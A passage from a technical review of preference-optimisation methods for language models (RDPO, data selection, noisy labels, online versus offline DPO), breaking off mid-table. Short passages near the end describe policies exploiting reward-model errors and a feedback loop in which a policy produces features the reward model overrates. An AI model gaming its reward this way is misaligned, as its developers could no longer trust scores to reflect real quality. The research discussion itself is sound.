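Rating DPO (RDPO), one of the methods in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, puts the ratings back into the objective. It adds a multiple of each response's rating, β/β₁, to the reward that the policy maximises. A small β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. Let D be the policy's implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and G the gap between their ratings. The derivation of DPO then gives

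loss = −log σ(D − (β/β₁) G)

When β and β₁ are both 0.1, as in the main experiments, RDPO subtracts the rating gap from D. If D is 1 for two pairs, DPO gives both the same gradient weight, σ(−1) = 0.27. RDPO gives a pair a weight of 0.32 if its ratings differ by 0.25 and 0.88 if they differ by 3.

A second method, ML-RDPO (ML for maximum likelihood), treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap, with variance V:

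loss = −log σ(D) + (G − D)² / (2V)

The first term is DPO's loss, and the second pulls the implicit reward gap towards the rating gap. Developers can leave out the second term for pairs without ratings.

RDPO's regret is at most of order √(C_max × the smaller of E_pref and E_rating), where C_max is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent. E_pref is the error that remains after learning from the binary labels, and it shrinks as 1/n. E_rating is the mean squared error of the rating gaps on the dataset's responses. The method therefore does about as well as it could with the better of the two sources, labels or ratings. But this requires setting β₁ to β × E_rating/E_pref, and developers know neither error. E_rating also doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so with enough comparisons the ratings stop helping.

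For ML-RDPO, the bound is of order

√(C_max × the smaller of R²e^R and R² + V × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where "the smaller of" applies to the two expressions R²e^R and R² + V, and the logarithm multiplies the result. If rewards range up to R = 5 and V = 1, these two expressions are about 3,700 and 26. Ignoring constants, ratings then reduce the number of pairs needed by a factor of more than 140. The reason is the one in the earlier example, that wins and losses say little about wide gaps. Adding χPO's penalty would replace C_max with the comparison policy's own coverage, but the researchers found that it could make training numerically unstable.

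ML-RDPO's guarantee assumes that ratings differ from the true gap only by random error, independent of the binary label. UltraFeedback violates the independence assumption because its labels come from the same GPT-4 scores as its ratings. Its rating errors may not be random either. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, averaging over more pairs won't remove the error.

The main experiments used UltraFeedback and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Among about nine methods, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and ML-RDPO in two. An older method that also uses ratings won the sixth. Part of the difference between RDPO and DPO may come from a looser KL penalty. If the ratings are accurate, RDPO's objective counts the reward twice, which has the same effect as halving the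 penalty. DPO ran with β = 0.1 and could have had the same looser penalty with a smaller β.

One test simulated bad ratings by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. RDPO quickly got worse with β₁ = 1/40, which makes it rely heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. In another test, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

### Why fewer pairs might be better

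Deng and colleagues argue that errors in the labels make a learner underestimate reward gaps. Suppose the true gap is 2, but an error shifts it to 4 or 0, with equal chance, before the judge chooses. The better response then wins 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall. A learner that doesn't account for the error infers a gap of only 1.05.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is to keep the pairs with the widest gaps, where an error is less likely to have changed which response won. This introduces the opposite bias, because a gap may be wide only because an error inflated it. Their method relies on the two biases offsetting each other. They acknowledge that training also needs regularisation or early stopping, since the loss on cleanly separated pairs keeps falling as the estimated gaps grow.

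Their method, BeeS, measures each gap in at least two ways. One measure comes from an external reward model. The other is the implicit reward of a small model that they train with DPO on a random sample of the data. BeeS converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, and combines two such probabilities p₁ and p₂ as

p = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If both sources give a pair 0.9, the combined value is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, so a pair needs support from both to rank near the top. This matters because the two sources often disagree. On UltraFeedback, some pairs with a wide implicit gap had a strongly negative gap under the external model. Implicit gaps from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were closely correlated, so a small model can score pairs for a larger one.

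The external reward model brings in preferences from other data, so the result doesn't show how much a learner could get from UltraFeedback alone. The same limitation applies to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which audited several preference datasets and found many pairs where the two responses had close reward scores or the rejected response scored higher. Filtering on prompt quality and reward scores improved results across models and benchmarks.

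### Hard pairs or easy pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, select pairs without an outside reward model. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and use each model to compute the loss on the half it wasn't trained on. After three splits, every pair has three scores from models that weren't trained on it. They then discard the hardest pairs, those with the highest average loss, and train on the rest from easy to hard. Keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 9 to 16% compared with ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order made little difference.

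Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They use a preference-trained Llama 3 model to measure each pair's implicit reward gap, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that DPO makes larger updates on these pairs and so learns more from them.

| Study | Pairs kept | Models that score the pairs | Share kept | Result compared with the full dataset |
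|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Wide gaps under every measure | An outside reward model and a small DPO model | 10% | 3 to 8 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Lowest loss | Six models trained on halves of the same dataset | 50% | 9 to 16% higher |
| Qi and colleagues | Smallest implicit gap | An outside model before and after preference training | 10% | Between equal and 2.4 points higher |

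The last two rules rank pairs by nearly the same quantity, because the DPO loss rises as the implicit reward gap falls. Qi and colleagues use the signed gap, so they first select pairs where the scoring model prefers the rejected response. Gao and colleagues would discard those pairs first. The scoring models differ, which may explain part of the conflict, but the two rules can't both be good general advice. On UltraFeedback, the only dataset common to all three studies, the evidence leans towards easy pairs. Training on the hardest tenth only matched training on the full dataset, whereas both methods that favour clear preferences did better than the full dataset.

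Gao and colleagues attribute their result to the limits of the model being trained. When they trained Qwen models on a small, carefully curated dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't help, and they conclude that label errors aren't the main cause. But the test can rule out only that most of these labels are wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong.

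Another weakness is that they chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, which is also one of their final tests. Plain DPO had no comparable setting to tune on those prompts.

Selection also takes computing time. The six scoring models used by Gao and colleagues need about as much training as three full runs. Qi and colleagues' method took 83 minutes on one dataset, including scoring, compared with 126 minutes for training on the whole dataset, but it requires a model that someone else has already aligned.

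Some methods select pairs by how they relate to one another instead of scoring each pair alone. *DOG-DPO* (2026) selects pairs that express different kinds of preference. Across six benchmarks, training on the 11.6% of pairs it selected from several safety datasets was competitive with training on all the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that filtering only for clear preferences may discard the best responses and so worsen coverage.

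### Quality against the number of pairs

The most revealing numbers in the study by Qi and colleagues come from their baseline, a random tenth of each dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before preference training:

| Dataset | Number of pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
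| Skywork | 77,000 | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Training on a random tenth of the pairs achieved at least 92% of the improvement from the full dataset, and on Skywork it did better than the full dataset. Random selection therefore provides most of the benefit that appears to come from clever selection.

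This could mean that the other pairs contain little new information, or that DPO fails to use it. The length of training may also matter. With the same number of passes, a tenth of the data means a tenth of the updates, so the smaller runs may stop before overoptimization sets in. Comparing runs with an equal number of updates would help separate these explanations.

Explicit reward models lost more from the same cut. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, models trained on a random tenth of the pairs scored 1.3 to 6.2 points lower than those trained on all of them. The scales aren't comparable, but the pattern fits the view that the extra pairs contain information the policy doesn't learn through DPO. Selecting the hardest tenth instead recovered some of the loss. On Skywork, however, it lowered accuracy on reasoning from 84% with the full dataset to 61%, while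 raising accuracy on difficult chat questions from 69% to 78%.

Curves of quality against the number of pairs would be the most direct measure of sample efficiency, but they are scarce. Qi and colleagues give one for reward models trained on increasing shares of SHP, adding the hardest pairs first. Accuracy was 62.8% with 5% of the pairs, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of them. Larger shares also include easier pairs, so the curve mixes the effect of quantity with that of difficulty.

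Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, report two points on the curve for plain DPO in each of three languages. A reward model compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained one on 1,000 prompts:

| Model | Language | Win rate with fewer pairs | Win rate with 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | French | 56.2% (4,000 pairs) | 54.0% |
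| Gemma 270M | Catalan | 61.4% (4,000 pairs) | 62.9% |
| Gemma 270M | Romanian | 71.4% (4,000 pairs) | 75.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | French | 64.9% (8,000 pairs) | 67.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Catalan | 59.5% (8,000 pairs) | 68.2% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Romanian | 59.1% (8,000 pairs) | 65.3% |

Ten times as much data barely helped the small model, and differences of about two points could be due to chance. Five times as much helped the larger model more. But two data points can't show where the gains from more data level off, and neither model is close to current ones in size or ability.

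The starting point mattered more for the small model. Lin, Son and colleagues first trained it on preferences in other languages using meta-learning, which looks for initial weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. The model then reached 66.6% with 4,000 French pairs, compared with 54.0% with 40,000 French pairs and no earlier training. With 100 pairs in the target language, the same approach improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The earlier training used fewer than 20,000 pairs, so other people's preferences in other languages helped this model more than another 36,000 French pairs did.

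### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Selection might also save money on labels, if developers could tell in advance which comparisons will be informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested this in online DPO. In each round, the current model writes several responses per prompt, and a judge labels some pairs of them. The active method first selects the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the widest implicit reward gap. The baseline labels the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

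The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model as the judge, both methods won 50–60% of comparisons against the starting model, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Active selection also made each round take about 20 times as long.

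Active selection did help in one case. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with DeBERTa as the judge and 9.6 with a safety-specific reward model. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point. Policies trained with DeBERTa could win over 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks, so a high win rate did not rule out such damage.

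Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and their result doesn't contradict the studies that filter a fixed dataset. Their method must choose pairs before they are labelled, and all its candidates come from the current model. A filter for old data can use the label, check whether another model agrees with it, and remove responses from models that no longer resemble the one in training. The optimal designs in the previous section also choose pairs before labelling, but they deliberately include responses that the policy rarely gives.

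### Learning from weak responses

If the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either, even poor responses could make useful training data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a deliberately trivial preference for more bold section headings. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

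The model learned from these pairs which direction to move in, but they contained no information about how far to move. The experiment illustrates both how much a model can learn from a small contrast and what a binary label leaves out.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge, and this assumption matched GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time.

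| Preference data for Tülu 3 | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The same recipe matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model, with an average of 55.0 compared with 54.8.

Calling the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model "weak" needs some qualification. It was about as good as the untrained Tülu model on average, but it solved 63% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with Tülu's 31%, so some of its preferred answers were better than Tülu could have written. The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models are a cleaner test because the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11 points below Tülu on average. Training Tülu on these pairs still improved its score by two points.

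Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from seven Qwen models of different sizes to find out how large the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers should be. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less, and raising it added little once they were about as good as the trained model's own. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also reports poor results from narrow gaps, though its pairs came from 200 new responses per prompt.

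Training on two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) and the rejected ones from models with 14 or 32 billion, which were also much stronger than Tülu. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught Tülu to avoid good answers. Absolute ratings could have flagged these pairs, but a binary label records only which answer was preferred.

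They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. The classifier is defined by a direction in space, and its error rate depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the student is 37° off and misclassifies 20% of points, while two teachers are 60° and 73° off and misclassify 33% and 40%. Imitating either teacher would tend to make the student worse. But training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions, which points partly towards the correct direction.

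The teachers' mistakes pull the student in other directions. They do the most harm when they coincide with the student's mistakes, which is unlikely in many dimensions. The useful part of the signal is (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²), where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. Here it is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. It shrinks as the student improves, and training has to stop before the teachers' mistakes accumulate. The theorem uses a simplified loss without a reference policy, so it explains why weak pairs can help but doesn't predict how much a language model will gain.

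### Wrong labels

A label that favors the worse response may accurately record the judge's verdict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 still loses 27% of the time, and the learner needs those losses to estimate the gap. The label may also have been flipped, so that it records a verdict the judge never gave. A single binary label isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

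Flipped labels do the most damage when the policy is confident. Suppose it correctly predicts that a judge will pick a response with probability 99%. If the label is flipped, DPO's loss for that pair rises from 0.01 to 4.6, and the update moves the implicit reward gap in the wrong direction. The gradient with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. SquareχPO's squared loss reduces it to 0.02, but correct labels also have little effect when the policy is confidently wrong.

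Limiting the force doesn't remove the bias. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a response that should win 99% of the time wins only 89.2%. Both losses then lead the learner to a reward gap of 2.1 instead of 4.6. When the flip rate q is known, the learner can correct for it. Write each label as y = 1 or y = −1. Random flips multiply its average by 1 − 2q, so multiplying the labels by c = 1/(1 − 2q) restores the average. The loss, with p as the policy's predicted probability that y = 1, becomes

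loss = (2p − 1 − cy)²

In the example, the average label falls from 0.98 to 0.784, and multiplying by c = 1.25 brings it back to 0.98. The correction also magnifies random variation, so the learner needs about c² times as many pairs, or 56% more.

When developers flip labels themselves to protect the judges' privacy, they know the exact flip rate. Randomised response reverses each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), so nobody can be sure what a particular judge chose. Smaller values of ε give more privacy. With ε = 1, 27% of labels are flipped, and the learner needs about 4.7 times as many pairs as it would without the flipping.

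Zhou and colleagues prove that SquareχPO can handle this privacy noise together with arbitrary corruption. If a fraction α of the labels comes from an unknown source before the privacy step, regret is at most of order

e^(2R) × (V/R) × √C(π*) × [c √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α]

where V again limits the implicit reward gaps and is at least R. If the corruption happens after the privacy step, √α becomes √(αc), because the correction magnifies the corrupted labels too. An earlier noise-corrected version of DPO had a guarantee that shrinks only as n^(−1/4) for linear models, so that halving regret takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four. For general models, its bound never reaches zero.

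More data reduces the privacy term but not the corruption term. With R = V = 1, C = 2 and a fraction α = 1% of labels corrupted, the corruption term is about 1.04, ignoring constants, which exceeds the range of rewards. It falls to 0.1 only if fewer than one label in 10,000 is corrupted. Zhou and colleagues believe that a better proof could replace √α with α, and 1% corruption would then contribute about 0.1.

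## Why fresh samples help when no new preferences are collected

Training on fresh responses often beats training directly on the old comparisons, even when a reward model fitted to those comparisons supplies every new label. Missing responses and wrong labels in the dataset can't explain the difference, because they limit every method that learns from it.

### What the data-processing argument rules out

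Let P stand for the judges' preferences, D for the dataset, r̂ for a reward model fitted to D, and L for the labels that r̂ gives to new responses. Each step uses only the output of the one before, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(P; L) ≤ I(P; r̂) ≤ I(P; D)

The mutual information I(P; D) is how much seeing D reduces uncertainty about P. A binary label carries at most one bit, so 1,000 pairs carry at most 1,000 bits about the judges' preferences, and even a million new labels from r̂ can't raise that total.

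Two methods that start from the same preference pairs and the same network have the same information. If one does better, then apart from luck and tuning, the gap shows how much of that information the other leaves unused.

The inequality still allows fresh samples to help in several ways. They can make the computation easier, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the solution, an example given by Swamy and colleagues. They can also help because of the form of the model and its objective, since many policies can fit the same pairs equally well and differ on everything else. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) emphasises that DPO drops a constraint that RLHF imposes, so DPO allows all of RLHF's solutions and more.

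The third is what the network learned in pretraining. The reward model starts as a language model that has already learned a good deal about what people like from ordinary text, but the inequality treats D as its only source of information about preferences. DPO starts from the same network but may use what it learned in pretraining less effectively.

Suppose judges have marked down padded answers to many cooking questions, and during training the policy starts to pad its answers about history. The cooking comparisons are evidence that this is a mistake, but DPO can fail to correct it because its loss depends only on the stored responses. A reward model trained on those comparisons can correct it by giving low scores to the policy's new, padded history answers.

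### Five explanations tested at Google DeepMind

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to find the cause of the gap by elimination. They used four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. For each dataset, they fitted a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, which relabelled the pairs and later judged the results in place of people. The policies had 770 million parameters, as did the "proxy" preference model that labelled fresh responses. The proxy learned only from the relabelled pairs, so online and offline training had the same preference data.

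Both also used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO. With h as the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's,

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's loss rises again once h passes a target value. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, at which point the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is 148 times what it was at the start.

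Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training, but only one configuration for online training. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with the largest differences on the summarization and helpfulness datasets.

**Data coverage.** Tang and colleagues tested whether online training wins because its responses are more varied. They saved every batch from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Replaying the batches in their original order reproduces the run, because every update is the same. When they shuffled the batches, most of the advantage disappeared, and the results were little better than ordinary offline training except on the Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

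The shuffled dataset contains every response and label that the online run used, including responses from its best policies, so greater variety alone can't explain the gap. But the result is compatible with the stricter condition that Song and colleagues proved for DPO, which requires the data to cover every policy the model might become. A policy trained on shuffled batches makes its own mistakes, and the stored responses may contain none of them. In an online run, a mistake that becomes common appears in the next batch, where the preference model can penalize it.

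Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training falls short because its responses are too poor. They drew both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which was far better than the starting model, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. They also tried widening the contrast by pairing a response from the final policy with one from an earlier stage, but this didn't solve the problem either. In the datasets that worked, each pair had at least one response from the starting model.

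A likely reason is that IPO adjusts only relative probabilities. If the starting model gives each of two excellent responses a probability of 10⁻²⁰, making one twelve times as likely and the other a twelfth as likely produces a ratio of 144, close to the target of 148. Both responses remain so rare that the model's answers don't change. These pairs contained new preference information, because the golden model had judged responses absent from the original data, but that information was of little use to a policy so unlikely to produce those responses. Geng and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to train Tülu on pairs from two much stronger models fits the same pattern.

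The proxy preference models ranked 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxies were also more accurate than the offline policies on responses generated during online training, although the proxies' accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data. So far, this supports the view that a policy is a poor substitute for a reward model.

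But offline policies whose implicit rewards ranked the dataset's pairs more accurately didn't produce better responses. The online policies produced the best responses, yet they ranked those pairs correctly slightly less than half the time. Their sampling distribution kept changing, so they never converged on classifying any fixed set of pairs.

Contrastive losses such as DPO and IPO can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further. To test whether this causes the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues switched to Best-of-2, a loss that imitates the preferred response and ignores the other. Online training remained ahead on two of the three datasets in this test, but this time offline training on the shuffled online data matched it. Coverage therefore accounts for the gap under Best-of-2 but not under the contrastive loss.

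Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, did better than the original ones, but online training stayed ahead. On two of three datasets, larger policies made much better use of the shuffled online data, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training closed more slowly. The evidence against the coverage explanation therefore weakens with scale, and most models in use now are larger than any that Tang and colleagues trained.

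The Chatbot Arena data were an exception throughout. Shuffling reduced performance only slightly under IPO, offline Best-of-2 was at least as good as its online version, and ordinary offline and online training performed similarly with the 3-billion-parameter policy. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning responses may be sufficient on this dataset. If so, no single cause explains the gap across all preference datasets.

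These tests are also limited in what they can show about offline learning in general. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that the case for online training rests largely on experiments with DPO and closely related losses. A different offline loss might not have the same weakness.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues removed more of the differences between the two methods. They trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries with DPO, using the same settings for both methods. The reward model started from the same network as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model ranked first and last.

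Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same with fewer comparisons. Extra updates didn't explain the gap, because a second pass over the original pairs didn't match the gain from fresh summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

They then looked for evidence against the usual explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly changed the win rate, though it should have helped if redundant samples make the optimisation easier, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku. Adding the KL penalty to DPO, as in Song and colleagues' HyPO, leaves part of the gap, so online training doesn't seem to help only by enforcing that penalty better.

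Another test used a dataset in which the starting model had written every summary. One round of online DPO from that model, using new responses labelled by a reward model, did about as well as offline DPO. A round that began from the offline DPO policy still brought an improvement. New responses therefore helped only after the policy had moved away from the model that wrote the stored ones. This favours explanations that involve where the responses come from over those that involve the reward model alone.

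Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that a rule for judging can be simpler, and so easier to learn, than the policy that follows from it. In a maze, for example, a few successful and unsuccessful routes may be enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Learning the best policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn in every square.

They propose that many language tasks have such a generation–verification gap and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The two-stage method first finds a simple reward model that fits the comparisons. It then considers only policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas DPO searches all policies, including ones that fit the pairs but correspond to no simple standard of quality. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would give the same result if it searched only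 the smaller set, under conditions similar to those for their earlier equivalence theorem. The only practical way they know to restrict the search is to train a reward model and then optimise a policy against it.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the preference for simple rewards comes from the learning method, not from the new samples. Similarly, a statistician who prefers straight lines can predict from a few points where a more flexible curve would predict poorly.

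For summarisation, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as ones of equal size, so judging seems fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues then changed the task to remove the difference in difficulty:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging. Online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.
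- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference written by a person. To judge by this standard, a model effectively has to know the reference, and if it knows the reference it can simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

Both results agree with the hypothesis, but each change also affects something else that could explain the result. Coverage is far better for two-word summaries than for 30-word ones, which would also make fresh samples less valuable. If every word has ten plausible alternatives, the data-generating policy writes a particular two-word summary about once in 100 attempts and a particular 30-word summary about once in 10³⁰. With ROUGE-L, a reward model fitted to a limited number of pairs may be too inaccurate to help, regardless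 of why reward models normally help.

The constant gap across dataset sizes is also inconclusive. The hypothesis implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but Swamy and colleagues argue that they would need many more summarisation comparisons than they had to see this happen.

Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles poses a problem for one version of the argument, because the implicit reward was accurate even though the policy couldn't write a correct route. Swamy and colleagues could reply that fitting a reward to familiar kinds of pairs is not the same as learning a good policy.

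The gap in difficulty between verifying and producing also varies. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models learning invented facts are better at verifying them than at producing them, but only within a limited range of exposure. If Swamy and colleagues are right, fresh samples should help only within that range.

### How often the responses need refreshing

Fresh responses may help even if the policy doesn't write new ones after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how old the responses can be by varying s, the number of updates between refreshes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user prompts, where an outside reward model ranked the responses. The offline runs used responses from the starting model. They also compared these runs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that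 scores each response relative to the average of a group of responses to the same prompt.

| Training | s | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
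| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first two tests measure the percentage of correct answers. The other two compare responses to user prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. On user prompts, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, but refreshing every 10 closed 93% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 updates closed only 39% of the gap, while refreshing every 5 closed 95%. With an older GPT-4 judge, refreshing every 10 updates closed at least 95% of the gap on both tests, so the lower Arena-Hard result may be due to the judge as much as the training.

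Both sources of labels add information, so these runs don't address why fresh samples help when no new preferences are collected. In some configurations, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy along with the model that wrote the responses, which lets the policy move further from its starting point than an offline run can. The runs do show that slightly stale responses are nearly as useful as current ones, as Tang and colleagues also found when they shuffled their batches only slightly.

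This can lower costs because a developer can generate and score many responses in parallel between refreshes. *CoRe* (2026) describes a web-scale video search system that works this way. Its developers' experience is consistent with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap.

A method's tolerance for stale samples depends on its loss. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three reinforcement learning algorithms tested on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to localised instability. Once that instability is controlled, GRPO can learn from large batches of responses that the policy refreshes only a few times.

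### When fresh samples stop helping

More recent comparisons have not always reproduced the advantage of online training. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO, IPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy. They tuned each method separately and fitted the reward model for the online versions to the same preference data. GPT-5.2 judged the responses against those of the starting model:

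| Loss | HH-RLHF, offline | HH-RLHF, online | UltraFeedback, offline | UltraFeedback, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 74.0% |

Offline training did slightly better on HH-RLHF and slightly worse on UltraFeedback. The difference from Swamy and colleagues' result may come from the model, the data, the tuning or the way responses were selected. He and colleagues had the policy write two responses per prompt, whereas Swamy and colleagues used the best and worst of 25. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh samples may therefore come from choosing among many of them.

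He and colleagues also used fresh responses without an explicit reward model. Their method, Ultra-DPO, keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a term for new responses. This term raises the probability of responses whose implicit reward is above the policy's average for the prompt, while a separate penalty limits how far the policy moves. Its win rates were 87.8% on HH-RLHF and 77.9% on UltraFeedback, the highest in the comparison. With half of the HH-RLHF labels, it beat the other methods trained on all of them.

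By the data-processing inequality, the new responses contributed no information about preferences. The result is therefore strong evidence that DPO leaves information unused, and it shows that this information can be recovered without an explicit reward model. But when He and colleagues reduced the penalty on new responses almost to zero, the policy moved rapidly away from its reference and the win rate fell.

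Their experiments also raise doubts about how to interpret Tang and colleagues' observation that online policies rank old pairs badly. As online policies moved further from the reference, their accuracy on held-out human judgements fell below 50%. Tang and colleagues treat low accuracy as a harmless result of the policy's responses shifting away from those in the old pairs, whereas He and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because a policy may disagree with judges about responses it no longer writes and still write responses they like.

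A weak judge can reverse the advantage of fresh samples. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a 0.5-billion-parameter model, trained only on the offline human labels, to supply preferences for a 3-billion-parameter policy. On HH-RLHF, the policy scored 61.3 when the small model labelled responses from the dataset and 55.1 when it labelled the policy's own. The judge's labels were probably less reliable on the policy's responses because they differed from the responses it was trained on.

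Fresh samples may not help even when an outside reward model scores them. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which the policy produces features that the reward model overrates, and training on those scores makes the policy produce more of them.

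### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most comparisons change several things at once: who writes the responses, who labels them, how many candidates there are and how strongly the penalty applies. A better experiment would start every run from one dataset and one network, give each the same number of updates and candidate responses, and tune each separately:

| Responses | Labels | What a gain over plain DPO would indicate |
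|---|---|---|
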